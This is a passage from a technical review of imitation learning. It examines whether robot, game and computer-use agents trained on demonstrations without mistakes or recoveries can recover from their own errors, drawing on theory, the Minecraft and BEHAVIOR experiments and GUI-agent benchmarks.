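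When recordings contain no recoveries, a learner's error can grow exponentially. In an example simplified from earlier work, the state is a single number x, which the demonstrator keeps at zero. The next state is either 1.1x + u or −1.1x + u, where u is the action, and the learner doesn't know which rule applies. Because the demonstrator never leaves zero, every recorded action is zero and the recordings are identical under both rules. If the learner starts slightly off zero and the first rule holds, the action u = −1.1x returns the state to zero in one step. Under the second rule, the same action multiplies the error by 2.2 at each step, or about 2,650 times in ten steps. Doing nothing lets the error grow by 10% per step under either rule.

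A single recording in which the demonstrator strayed from zero and came back would have shown which rule applies. This is the clearest theoretical case for including recoveries, because no number of faultless demonstrations contains the information the learner needs after its first error.

The main theorem shows that errors can compound even in systems that would settle down by themselves if the learner did nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems of this kind in which the error of any smooth, deterministic policy learned only from the demonstrations grows by a factor of at least 1.05 per step, up to a ceiling. At that minimum rate, it grows about 130-fold over 100 steps. If the system may be unstable, the factor is 2 per step for every kind of policy learned from the demonstrations. In their experiments on the stable construction, the policy's errors on held-out demonstrations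 shrank during training while its performance in use got worse, and random actions did better than every learned policy.

These are worst cases, built to be hard. The walking figure of Foster and colleagues also has continuous actions, yet longer tasks brought no significant penalty. Simchowitz and colleagues describe several ways to avoid the problem, and the most relevant to video is to spread out the training data. If the demonstrator's states are scattered widely enough around the ideal path, and the demonstrator steers back from them, the error of plain behaviour cloning no longer grows exponentially. Small wobbles followed by small corrections are enough, without dramatic rescues, and random disturbances during recording can produce them. Even a polished video probably keeps many of these wobbles, so it may teach an agent to correct a slight tilt, but a cross-threaded screw is much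 further from the ideal path.

The other solutions change the policy, for example by having it predict a "chunk" of several actions and carry them all out before observing again. The robot can't notice mistakes during a chunk, but it also can't react wrongly to them, and if the system is stable, the error shrinks by itself. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking together with deliberately collecting more varied data, on the grounds that no change in the learning procedure alone can prevent errors from growing exponentially.

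*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) quantifies how much chunking reduces compounding error. In the worst case, a one-step policy's error doubles at each step, growing by a factor of 2^T over T steps. Chunks of k actions reduce that growth to about (k + 1)^(T/k), which is a factor of about 1.27 per step for chunks of ten. A policy that chooses each action from an earlier state, without any chunks, achieves the same reduction, so the common explanation that chunking helps by leaving fewer decisions to get wrong is incomplete.

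It is unclear how much this matters for actual robot policies. In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026), six policies that predict one action at a time had average success rates of 0.5% to 9.8% across 51 manipulation tasks. Compounding errors are a plausible reason, but there could be others. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tested this explanation more directly by reducing compounding errors in several ways and checking whether predicting long chunks of actions lost its advantage. The advantage changed only modestly, and compounding played a significant part only with the smallest training set, of 100 demonstrations. It mattered more whether the demonstrator had acted on the current situation alone or also on what had happened before.

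*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) comes closest to measuring r. It introduces an error into a policy's action and tracks how the error changes. The error clearly shrank in few states. Letting the policy observe again and replan often stopped the error from growing but rarely made it shrink. In the two-state model, such a policy stays off course without drifting further. The study concludes that standard imitation learning can't be relied on to produce recovery.

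### What filtering by outcome keeps

So far the demonstrations were either faultless or complete. Most collections are neither, because their makers have removed some mistakes and left others in.

Filtering by outcome has an advantage, which follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose that at some point in a task, people choose each of two actions equally often. The first leads to success 90% of the time and the second 30%. Of 200 attempts, 90 with the first action succeed and 30 with the second. Keeping only the successes leaves 120 attempts, 75% of which show the better action. An agent that copies these proportions succeeds 75% of the time, compared with 60% for the people it learned from.

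Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that this holds in general. In each state, filtering multiplies each action's share by its success rate and divides by the average success rate. An agent that learns the resulting proportions exactly can't do worse than the original demonstrators. The relative improvement in each state is the square of the success rates' standard deviation divided by their mean. In the example, the success rates are 30 points above and below a mean of 60%, so the relative improvement is (0.3/0.6)², or 25%, which raises the success rate from 60% to 75%.

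When filtering doesn't help, it does little harm. Russo gives the example of two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Filtering raises the average success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the gain available from always choosing the better option. Russo's guarantee is for a single, fixed definition of success, so it is compatible with an earlier finding that imitating past successes doesn't necessarily improve a policy. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) reported that finding for methods that label each attempt with whatever it achieved and then imitate it as a way of achieving that.

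Filtering out failed attempts disproportionately removes examples of difficult states. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attempts run into a crooked screw, and 20 of these still end with a finished table. Of the other 900, 810 succeed. The filtered collection then contains 830 attempts, and only 20 of them, or 2.4%, include the crooked screw, down from 10%. The agent therefore gets little practice in the states where it is most likely to fail.

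However, the filter kept all 20 successful recoveries. It removed the 80 attempts in which the person failed to free the screw, and a policy that simply copies actions would have learned to repeat those failures.

If the makers edit out the slip and the recovery, the share of crooked screws falls to zero, and collecting more videos does not raise it. The 20 tables still count as successes, and their videos look like the other 810. In the recurrence, an agent trained on the filtered collection has at least some basis for a positive r, while one trained on the edited collection has to rely on generalisation, physics or other data.

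A collection that contains only successes can still include many recoveries. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) examined successful runs by AI agents that type commands into a computer. Across four training settings and 36 tasks, 148 of 353 successful runs (42%) contained an error that the agent then diagnosed and repaired. The share is probably lower for furniture, since a failed command usually prints an error message and often does no lasting damage.

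### When luck looks like skill

Attempts also succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to what the person did. Russo points out that keeping only the successes selects for good actions and also for "lucky draws" from the environment, which an agent can't copy.

Whether this matters for the crooked screw depends on why the screw is crooked. If the cause is careless aiming, the filtered data over-represent careful aiming, so the agent will meet fewer crooked screws than the original demonstrators did. But if one screw in ten has a manufacturing fault, the agent will meet the problem in 10% of its attempts, although it appears in only 2.4% of the training data. This mismatch can't arise in a deterministic environment.

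Luck does more damage when the standard for success is too high. Suppose half of the people building a table drill a pilot hole for each screw, take ten minutes and always succeed. The other half skip the drilling. One in five of them finishes in six minutes, and the rest split the wood. An agent that copies everyone succeeds 60% of the time. If we keep every video with a finished table, 83% of the videos show pilot holes, and an agent that copies them succeeds about 87% of the time. But if we keep only videos of people who finished in under eight minutes, none of them show pilot holes, and an agent trained on them splits the wood in four out of five attempts.

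Russo finds the same pattern in a simulated choice among 100 options, where one option reliably yields about 0.9 and the other 99 average 0.5 but vary widely. Raising the threshold for success helps a great deal at first, because the reliable option passes and the others mostly don't. Beyond a certain point, only the volatile options can pass, and the filtered policy becomes worse than choosing at random. He notes that earlier researchers described this failure as "counting on luck".

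A highlight reel applies such a threshold by showing only the trick shot that went in. The viewer can't tell whether it was the player's second try or their two-hundredth, and neither can an agent, unless it gets the misses from somewhere else. A plain tutorial on building a table is much less misleading in this respect, because all that matters is that the table stands.

### Consistent actions or varied states

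If missing recoveries leave an agent lost in unfamiliar states, collecting footage of as many states as possible is only part of the solution, Belkhale and colleagues argue. They call a dataset good if it keeps the trained policy close to the states in the data, and identify two properties that affect this: how far the policy's actions differ from the demonstrator's, and how much the next state varies after the same action in the same state.

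The mismatch between the states the policy visits and those in the data is provably at most a sum of the differences in action, each weighted in proportion to the number of steps remaining. In a 100-step task, a given difference at the first step counts ten times as much as one with ten steps to go. Training can keep the difference small in states that occur in the data, but nothing limits it in other states, which is where missing recoveries cause harm.

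But when data are limited, covering a greater variety of states leaves fewer examples of each. And if people act differently in the same state, the policy has trouble learning what to do there. In several datasets recorded by people, Belkhale and colleagues found that less consistent actions often went with worse policies, while a greater variety of states didn't always go with better ones. For variety, they recommend using different starting positions and natural noise in the system, with a demonstrator who responds to the noise consistently.

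Editing can improve a dataset as well as damage it. Pauses are known to make imitation learning harder, and a tutorial maker who cuts ten seconds of dithering may remove actions that no policy could have learned from. Some recoveries may also teach an agent very little, for example if one person backs a screw out, another forces it and a third taps it with a hammer. Twenty people who start from twenty different angles and all back the screw out would show the agent both the unfamiliar states and a clear way to recover from them.

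## What agents trained on web video or clean demonstrations do after a mistake

An early large-scale test of learning from internet video used Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools from them. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) searched the web with phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners", found about 270,000 hours of footage and kept about 70,000. They also paid people to play while software recorded every keypress and mouse movement. They trained an inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of these recordings and used it to label the web video with keypresses and mouse movements. They then trained a policy on the labelled video by behaviour cloning.

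The filter that removed 200,000 hours of video checked whether the footage showed the game's survival mode and was free of logos, webcam pictures and other overlays. Workers labelled 8,800 screenshots by these criteria, and a classifier trained on the labels was applied to the videos. It didn't check for mistakes, so footage of a player falling into lava could pass as easily as footage of one finishing a house. Several of the search terms were for "let's play" series, in which someone plays through a game at length, so the footage probably contains many retries, though Baker and colleagues didn't count them.

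### Why the Minecraft gap is hard to interpret

The policy learned to cut down trees, turn logs into planks and occasionally make a crafting table, which unlocks most of the game's other tools. It made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, while the paid players made 5.44. We can learn little about missing recoveries from this gap.

The count of crafting tables does not show what the policy did after a mistake. The policy also had no instructions. It imitated the whole range of things people do in Minecraft videos, and much of a long series takes place after the player already has a crafting table. Baker and colleagues then trained it further on about 3,000 of the same 70,000 hours, all from the beginnings of new games, and it made 2.5 times as many crafting tables. Since the policy had already trained on this footage, new examples of recovery can't explain the improvement.

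A second round of imitation had a much bigger effect. Paid players had ten minutes to build a simple house, and a policy fine-tuned on their recordings made 213 times as many crafting tables as the base policy. Multiplying the base policy's hourly figure by 213 gives about 40 an hour, seven times as many as the paid players made in their ordinary play. Players don't need that many crafting tables, so the number seems to measure what a policy tends to do at least as much as how well it handles difficulties.

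The software uploaded these recordings automatically every five minutes, so they were probably unedited and may have contained recoveries that the web videos lacked. But they also had true action labels and a single purpose, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these three differences.

Baker and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which an agent plays for itself and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The agent had ten minutes to obtain a diamond pickaxe and was rewarded for each item needed along the way. An agent that started from scratch earned almost no reward. One that started from the base policy learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces but never smelted the iron. The best agent started from the policy fine-tuned on early-game video. After about 1.3 million games, it made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of attempts, found diamonds in almost 20% and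 made the diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal did so in 57%, 15% and 12% of attempts, respectively.

During those games the agent had to keep playing after its own mistakes, such as dropping an item it needed. Behaviour cloning lacks this practice. Still, reinforcement learning would probably have helped even if the videos had been full of recoveries, because it also gave the agent a goal. Its success depended on what the agent had learned from video. Without a penalty for drifting away from the original policy, progress stalled after about 100,000 games, probably because the agent forgot skills before it had a use for them.

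### How newer game agents choose their footage

*D2E* (2025) extends the Video PreTraining recipe beyond Minecraft. It trains an inverse dynamics model on several kinds of recorded computer use, including games, so that the model can label YouTube footage of games that were not in its training data. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) does without such a model. It uses videos in which players show a picture of their gamepad in a corner of the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up, and software reads the actions from that picture.

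Magne and colleagues collected 71,000 hours of these videos, covering more than 1,000 games, and kept about 40,000 hours. They discarded any stretch in which the player did nothing more than half the time, because a policy trained on all the footage predicted "do nothing" too often. This filter removes pauses rather than failures, so it would keep footage of a player scrambling back onto a ledge after a bad jump but cut footage of one who stops to think.

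The videos last an average of 1 hour and 50 minutes, which suggests that most are long sessions rather than highlights. The gamepad display was originally popular mainly with speedrunners, who try to finish a game as fast as possible and may abandon a run after a serious mistake instead of recovering from it. Magne and colleagues searched for a mixture of casual and expert players, which should reduce this problem.

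The resulting policy completed a fair share of tasks in several games without further training, but the evaluation didn't count recoveries from mistakes. NitroGen predicts its next 16 actions from the current frame alone. If a failed attempt leaves the screen looking as it did before, the policy's input contains no sign of that attempt. Magne and colleagues found no benefit from adding earlier frames, perhaps because the tasks they chose rarely required memory.

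Some developers deliberately add human corrections to the training data. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained a policy called P2P on more than 8,300 hours of recorded human play, and they describe its best version as competitive with people in a variety of 3D games. According to *Cortex* (2026), P2P's training mix includes recordings of people correcting the agent, which make up less than 1% of the annotated data. It is hard to say whether that small share matters without comparing P2P to a version trained on none of these recordings.

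*ActSWM* (2026) comes closer to filtering out failure. In games that log deaths, its pipeline for recorded gameplay deletes all frames within a fixed time after each death. This removes the aftermath, which in many shooting games is mostly waiting to re-enter the match. The mistake that led to the death stays in, and so does any narrow escape.

None of these filters removes mistakes that the player corrects. Game videos are therefore poorly suited to studying the effects of heavy editing, at least when researchers gather long recordings. A robotics competition is a clearer case, though it involves no internet video.

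### A gripper that closes on air

The BEHAVIOR Challenge asks a simulated two-armed robot to do household chores, such as making popcorn in a microwave. The 2025 edition had 50 tasks, which took 6.6 minutes on average, and supplied 10,000 teleoperated demonstrations. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the winning entry. That entry fully completed about 12% of attempts and scored 26%, which includes partial credit for each goal condition met by the end of an attempt.

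If an operator failed at a step while recording a demonstration, the organisers' system rolled the simulation back to the start of that step and the operator tried again. The final recording shows only the successful attempt, much as if the failures had been edited out. An Excel tutorial maker does the same thing by hand when they restore the workbook after a typing error.

The robot often closed its gripper beside an object instead of around it. The demonstrations contained almost no examples of reopening the gripper after a miss, so the robot got stuck with its gripper shut. More generally, small deviations from the demonstrated path often made it freeze or move at random.

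Larchenko and colleagues fixed the gripper with a hand-written rule. If the gripper is fully closed at a stage where it was never closed in the demonstrations, the rule treats this as a missed grasp and opens the gripper. This returns the robot to a state that resembles its training data, from which the policy can try again, but it doesn't improve the robot's aim.

Adding the rule raised the score by a factor of 2.2 on 13 selected tasks in which missed grasps were common. Each task was attempted only three times, so the exact factor is uncertain, and the benefit over all 50 tasks may be smaller. But the policy was the same with and without the rule, so the comparison isolates the effect of lacking one recovery. In the two-state model, the rule raises r, the chance of getting back on course, without changing the rate of slips.

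Recorded recoveries might not have worked as well as the rule. The rule always detects a closed gripper, whereas a policy trained on examples would have to learn to detect one. Opening a gripper is also about the simplest recovery there is, and no such rule exists for recovering from a spilled drink.

### Recovery without examples of recovery

In the 2025 report, policies trained on a single task never tried to recover, but the same network trained on all 50 tasks sometimes did. It picked up fallen objects and occasionally reopened its gripper without the rule. One plausible reason is that a cup on the floor is unfamiliar to a policy trained only on a cup task, while other tasks may involve picking things up from the floor.

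The report is unclear about how much this helped. It describes the unprompted gripper openings as rare and says they contributed little to overall success, but elsewhere it calls recovery learned across tasks a key factor in improving the model. Both could be true if the second claim covers a wider range of recoveries, but the report gives no counts.

Larchenko and colleagues ended the 2025 report by predicting that fairly few hours of demonstrations, starting from states where the robot fails, could make it much more robust. Larchenko and Zarin tested this a year later with five new teammates. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's ninth-place entry to the 2026 challenge, which doubled the number of tasks to 100.

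In one task, turning on a radio, scripts rescued the robot from saved states in which the policy had failed. Adding these recoveries to the training data raised the success rate of a policy specialised in that task from about 50% to 60–75%. In another task, hanging pictures, the added recoveries fixed the failure they targeted, but the robot still didn't complete the task.

They also had a person take over from failed states in the task of setting up a coffee station, which produced 70 short corrections totaling about nine minutes. They then fine-tuned two copies of the same policy, one on the 200 ordinary demonstrations of the task and one on a mix in which 5% of the samples came from the corrections. The scores were 0.267 without corrections and 0.367 with them. The design is good because both copies received further training, but on different data. However, the difference in scores was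 not statistically significant (p = 0.131) and could easily be due to chance.

Larchenko and colleagues report that the main policy closed most of the gap with further training and no added recovery data. They suspect that recovery data mainly helps undertrained models. They never tested it on the final policy, so it might have helped there too. On the 50 tasks shared by both years, the score rose from 0.260 to 0.371, even though the robot had less time per attempt.

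The 2026 policy also attempted recoveries more often and with less hesitation. After dropping a beetroot, it picked the beetroot up and carried on. After putting a rubbish bin down too early, it placed a can straight into the bin, skipping the usual step of picking the bin up. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the policy recovered. The training data may also have contained some relevant cases, since the report mentions "almost no recoveries" but also explains how retries in the demonstrations were labelled. Even if only 1% of the 20,000 demonstrations contained such cases, that would be 200 demonstrations.

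The 2026 system kept a refined version of the gripper rule, so the team didn't rely on the policy to reopen the gripper on its own. However, the report doesn't include a test of the final policy without the rule.

### GPT-6 Astra as the robot's policy

Larchenko and colleagues replaced their learned policy with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, on 14 tasks where the policy was weak. Astra looked at camera images, measured distances from depth data and wrote short programs that moved the gripper or the base to a chosen position. It averaged 0.639 on these tasks, compared with 0.108 for the learned policy.

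Before the evaluation, Astra practised each task on training layouts. It could save the scene before a difficult step, try the step, check whether it had worked and return to the saved scene. After several failures it studied two or three human demonstrations of that step, compared the motion with its own and tried again. It then wrote down what worked, and each evaluation attempt started from a copy of that practice session. None of this changed the model's weights. An agent that uses clean footage will not necessarily fail. The demonstrations contained almost no recoveries, but Astra could make its own mistakes in practice and use the footage to find out what it was doing wrong.

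The comparison somewhat favors Astra because the team chose tasks where Astra had done better in trials or where the policy scored about zero. A typical attempt by Astra took 38 minutes, about 17 times longer than real time, and cost tens of dollars. The simulation paused while Astra thought, but a real object, such as a falling cup, would keep moving.

An earlier version of the system used Astra only for rescues. Another model watched the cameras, and when the learned policy stopped making progress, Astra took over for a short recovery and then handed control back. Larchenko and colleagues found no gain that they could attribute to these interventions. On two tasks that required attaching parts precisely, the score stayed at zero in all eight attempts. A recovery helps only to the extent that the policy can finish from the state it leads to, and on these tasks the policy couldn't do the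 precise step.

### Other reasons an agent gets stuck

Missing recoveries in the training data are one of several possible causes when an agent fails after a mistake. Too little training is a serious alternative. The 2025 BEHAVIOR policy had gone through its data only about twice by the deadline, and Larchenko and colleagues considered undertraining the main limit on its performance. The improvement in 2026 fits this view, but that policy also benefited from 50 additional tasks, a better description of task stages and several bug fixes. In Minecraft, policies began to make crafting tables only when they had more than 5,000 hours of training data.

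More training and more recoveries partly overlap as explanations. A better-trained policy makes fewer mistakes, and it may also generalise better to the states that follow a mistake. The BEHAVIOR results are evidence against the stronger claim that a policy can never do what its demonstrations leave out.

Operators steered the same robot that later had to do the tasks, and the system recorded their actual commands, so neither a mismatch between human and robot bodies nor poor action labels can explain the stuck gripper. Robots that learn from YouTube have both problems, and either could cause failures even if the footage were full of recoveries.

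Baker and colleagues tested how much label quality matters for web video. They trained inverse dynamics models on different amounts of recorded play, used each one to label the same early-game videos, and trained a separate policy on each set of labels. Policies improved until the labelling model had about 100 hours of training data, and hardly at all after that. More accurate labels of the same kind would therefore probably not have closed the crafting-table gap.

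This leaves open whether the labels were accurate during mistakes and recoveries. The best labelling model in Video PreTraining identified 90.6% of keypresses correctly, but Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pixels to Keys* that such overall figures can hide failures on rare actions. If a key matters only in emergencies and appears in 1% of frames, a model that always misses it loses just one percentage point of accuracy. So even when a video clearly shows a recovery, wrong labels could train the policy to do something else.

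Weak perception is harder to rule out. The 2025 BEHAVIOR team found that clearly degraded images had very little effect on success, so blurred vision was probably not the problem. But even sharp images could be incomplete or ambiguous. The head camera couldn't see the floor directly in front of the robot, where dropped objects may land. A robot lifting a radio at the start of a task also looks almost the same as one putting it back at the end, and the policy confused the two until the team gave it a separate record of the current stage. Astra had a different perception problem, missing grasps by centimetres when it estimated positions from images alone. Measuring the positions from depth data solved this.

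Sometimes a policy fails because the test scene differs from its demonstrations. The 2026 policy scored zero on cooking bacon, a task on which its predecessor had scored 0.757. In seven of the ten test kitchens, the tray was on a lower fridge shelf, about 41 centimetres below its position in every demonstration. There, the policy faced an unfamiliar scene before it had made any mistake, and it needed demonstrations with trays on low shelves. The shelf height can't be the whole explanation, because the policy also scored zero in the other three kitchens.

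When the 2025 team labelled the causes of failure in 15 of the 50 tasks, they attributed about a third of the failures to the robot being unable to pick things up or let go of them reliably. Behaviour that suggested an unfamiliar state was a smaller category. Missing recoveries may matter more than these labels suggest, because the labels don't separate the two causes cleanly. A clumsy grasp ruins an attempt only if the robot doesn't successfully try again, so many failures labelled as clumsiness may also be failures to recover.

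### The missing comparison

None of these studies trained the same agent on edited and unedited versions of the same footage, so the claim that editing makes agents brittle is an inference. The stuck gripper is the best evidence for it, but nobody trained a second robot on the attempts that the rollbacks erased.

The BEHAVIOR simulator would be a convenient place to test whether training on recoveries helps a policy recover from mistakes. Operators could record each failed step and their recovery, then return to the start of the step and record a clean attempt. One policy would train on the version with recoveries and the other on the clean version, with the same number of frames and the same amount of training. Researchers would then start both policies from the same saved states just after a mistake, such as a gripper closing without grasping the object, and count how often each one recovers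 and finishes the task.

Such a test needs many more attempts than the studies above could run for single interventions. If one policy succeeds 50% of the time and the other 60%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires nearly 400 attempts per policy. This is feasible in the simulator, since Larchenko and colleagues put the cost of a 1,000-attempt evaluation of their learned policy at about $300. Training the two policies would cost considerably more.

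## Computer-use agents and software tutorials

Researchers can more easily compare training with and without recoveries in computer-use agents, which operate ordinary programs by looking at screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes. If an agent deletes the wrong column of a spreadsheet, researchers can reset the virtual machine and replay the same actions to reproduce the mistake as often as they like. They can also insert a wrong click at any step, then use a script to check at the end whether the right values are in the right cells. Tutorials also suit these agents because the person in the video uses the same menus and much the same controls.

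### From screen recording to training steps

A screen recording may show a menu opening, but it doesn't store the click that opened it. *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that infers the clicks with a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text. The system samples two frames per second and selects those where the screen changed. The model processes 20 frames at a time and lists each action with its type, its target (such as "cell B2") and the frames where it starts and ends. The system then divides the video into short sequences and describes what each one achieves.

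Other projects train an inverse dynamics model to infer actions from video. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) used one to turn 39,000 YouTube videos into 1.52 million steps, or about 39 per video. *Watch and Learn* (2025) trained its model on more than 600,000 automatically labelled transitions between screens on the web, then used it to convert YouTube tutorials into actions.

Many agents write a short thought before each action, so developers add thoughts to the recordings. In *UI-TARS*, a paper on ByteDance's computer-use agent, Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025) showed a vision-language model each recorded action and asked for the thought behind it. A model that has been shown the next click can easily make up a reason for it, so the team also had an early version of their agent propose several thoughts and actions without seeing the recorded action. They kept a thought if its action matched the recording.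 They also wanted thoughts about spotting and correcting errors, but a recording without mistakes has few places for them.

Mistakes left in the edited video can be lost during this conversion. Liu and colleagues' system keeps only actions that matter to the video's main task, and only sequences that a model judges complete and coherent. The filter is meant to remove things like idle cursor movements, but it probably also removes some recoveries, because clicking on the wrong tab and then back again doesn't advance the task either. Without a filter, the agent may learn to copy mistakes, because an inverse dynamics model labels wrong clicks just as it labels right ones.

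### What tutorials offer without the mistakes

Tutorials can help agents even if they contain no recoveries. Training on the VideoAgentTrek steps raised an agent's success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a set of 369 tasks in real desktop programs, from 9.3% to 15.8%. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists this dataset as containing only perfect attempts. That may be slightly overstated, since long YouTube tutorials sometimes keep a small mistake, as one of the Excel creators said. The overall success rate doesn't show whether the agent got better at handling its own mistakes.

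Liu and colleagues' agent uses video tutorials without further training. It searches YouTube for videos about its task, and before each action it consults the short sequence that looks most useful, or none. On the 211 OSWorld tasks for which it found a relevant video, its success rate rose from 46.8% to 50.3%, a gain of about seven tasks that may be partly due to chance. Transcripts of the same videos made no difference, and written tutorials lowered the rate to 44.0%. Over all 361 tasks tested, the success rate with videos rose from 41.0% to 43.1%.

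Removing the filter for irrelevant actions lowered the success rate to 46.6%, about the same as without videos. For this use, discarding a few recoveries along with the irrelevant actions seems worthwhile, because an agent that needs to find a command gains little from watching someone open the wrong menu first.

A sequence without mistakes can even help an agent recover if the sequence starts from the screen where the agent is stuck. Liu and colleagues' agent checks at each step whether its current sequence still fits the screen, and looks for another if it doesn't. So after opening the wrong menu, it might find a clip that starts from that menu. They didn't measure how often this happens. The agent took an average of 28.8 steps per task with videos and 30.3 without, which suggests that the videos mainly helped it avoid some mistakes.

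### The developers' diagnosis

Qin and colleagues describe agents that repeatedly click an unresponsive button, which they blame on the training data. Annotators make sure that every action is correct, so most offline datasets contain "idealized, error-free trajectories" from which an agent can't learn to recover. They are writing about demonstrations that people recorded for training, rather than YouTube tutorials, but both leave out mistakes and recoveries.

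In *GUI-Reflection*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) make a similar diagnosis for phone agents and also measure whether models recognise failed actions. They showed a model two successive screenshots and asked whether the action between them had achieved a stated purpose. The base model recognised 51% of the failures. After ordinary training on screen images, it was much more likely to judge that an action had worked. Its accuracy on successful actions rose from 74% to 94%, but it recognised only 22% of the failures.

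Faultless demonstrations can't explain this decline, because the model had so far learned only to locate, describe and read things on the screen. An agent may stop noticing failures simply because its training doesn't include looking for them. After Wu and colleagues added exercises in spotting failed actions, undoing actions and trying again, the share of failures the model recognised rose to 94%. However, the exercises included questions of the same kind as the test.

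### Two ways to produce recoveries

To obtain recoveries, Qin and colleagues ran their agent on hundreds of virtual machines and had annotators look for its mistakes. The annotators labelled both what the agent should have done instead and what it should do next to recover. For example, if the agent closed a web page it meant to bookmark, the recovery label has it reopen the page and try the bookmark button again. The researchers trained the agent to imitate only the corrected steps, and in a later phase they also used the wrong steps, training it to prefer the corrected ones.

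Elsewhere in the same pipeline, reviewers cut off ordinary recordings at the first error and discarded the rest, including any recoveries, even though the developers were paying people to write recoveries for another part of the data.

The largest version of UI-TARS scored 24.6% on OSWorld with 50 steps per task, compared with 22.0% for Anthropic's Claude at the time. The corrections were part of a training set of about 50 billion tokens, so we can't determine from this score how much they contributed.

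Wu and colleagues avoided the need for annotators by creating mistakes from successful recordings. One method changes the goal. For example, a tap that opens the Wi-Fi settings becomes a mistake if the new goal is to turn on Bluetooth. A model then writes the next step, in which the agent notices the mistake and goes back or corrects it. The other method keeps the goal but inserts an action that has no effect, such as scrolling down at the bottom of a page, and adds a thought to the next step acknowledging that the action did nothing. Either method could in principle produce recoveries from a tutorial that contains none.

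They tested the result on the harder tasks in an Android environment of their own:

| Artificial mistakes in the training data | Learning from practice | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No | Successful runs only | 14.6% |
| Yes | Successful runs only | 23.6% |
| Yes | Successful runs and corrected mistakes | 34.7% |

The artificial mistakes were added to the ordinary data, so some of the first gain may come from having more data. The second gain reflects both recoveries and labels for what the agent should have done in the first place. The figures are therefore better evidence for the full training method than for recoveries in particular.

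### Starting agents after a mistake

Overall success rates mix the ability to avoid mistakes with the ability to recover from them. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by starting agents after a mistake has happened. Experts located the decisive mistake in each of about 1,500 failed runs by 12 agents and corrected any unrelated mistakes before it. The resulting test, GUI-RobustEval, has 1,216 cases. In each case, an agent takes over at most five steps after the mistake, with the earlier actions presented as its own, and has to finish the task.

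| Agent | Success, depth 0 | 1 step later | 3 steps later | 5 steps later | Notices the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 23.4% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT 5.1 with Jedi-7B | 55.8% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 39.6% | 34.2% | 27.8% | 23.3% | 38.0% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 45.5% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 25.9% | 50.3% |

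Bu and colleagues describe depth 0 inconsistently, as the state right after the mistake and as a history without any mistake, so the later columns are easier to interpret. All five agents do worse the longer the mistake has gone uncorrected. The two-state model, which assumes that every off-course state is equally easy to leave, is too optimistic here. A few further steps can leave more to undo, and they also lengthen the misleading history the agent has to read.

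The two GPT 5.1 rows show results with and without Jedi-7B, a small model that works out where on the screen to click. Adding it hardly changed how often the agent noticed the mistake, but success one step later rose from 16.5% to 44.2%. GPT 5.1 on its own often failed because it couldn't carry out the remaining steps, and more examples of recovery might not have fixed that.

### Mistakes that surface late

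Hu and colleagues found delays that were typically much longer than five steps. They joined short office and web tasks into longer workflows in which a later step depends on a value from an earlier one. Because they knew the correct value at every step, they could trace each failure to the first harmful action that the agent never undid. In 619 failed runs by six agents, this mistake became evident a median of 17 steps after the agent made it. Of the mistakes that became evident at all, 60% did so only at the last step.

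In one run, the user wanted his usual order from the restaurant chain Sweetgreen. The agent, Kimi-K3, failed to open the order history at step 3 but continued anyway. The mistake became apparent at step 43, when the agent reported that it had finished.

Hu and colleagues count an average of only 3.8 steps in Wu and colleagues' complete training traces. Each correction directly follows the artificial mistake. An agent can learn from these traces to compare its last action with the next screen. That doesn't help if it picks records from the wrong year, because the next screen then looks as expected. To find such a mistake, the agent has to check an earlier decision against the instructions, although nothing on the screen prompts it to.

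The mistake also has to be repaired differently. Going back one screen fixes a wrong tap, but a wrong figure may by now be in a spreadsheet, an email and a calendar entry. Undoing 17 steps would also destroy correct work. The agents in this test could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, so eventually they could no longer see the one that showed the mistake.

The artificial mistakes also tend to be execution errors, such as clicking in the wrong place, while real failures more often come from planning or perception. Hu and colleagues attribute 57% of the real failures to planning or perception and 19% to execution. They estimate that execution errors make up 71% of the mistakes in Wu and colleagues' data.

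However, the median of 17 steps isn't the typical delay for all mistakes. It excludes successful runs and mistakes the agent undid, such as clicking on the wrong tab and immediately clicking back. Hu and colleagues also designed the workflows so that early mistakes would spread.

### Whether human mistakes help

AgentNet is a dataset of 22,532 desktop demonstrations, averaging 18.8 steps each. It still contains some of the human demonstrators' mistakes, so it is a rough stand-in for unedited tutorials. Hu and colleagues list it as containing errors but no corrections, while Bu and colleagues found steps in it that reflect on a mistake and used 10,000 of them for training. The two groups may define a correction differently.

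Bu and colleagues trained the same model on four sets of 100,000 steps each:

| Training data | Success after a mistake | Success on OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| AgentNet without corrections | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| AgentNet, including 10% corrections of human mistakes | 11.5% | 16.1% |
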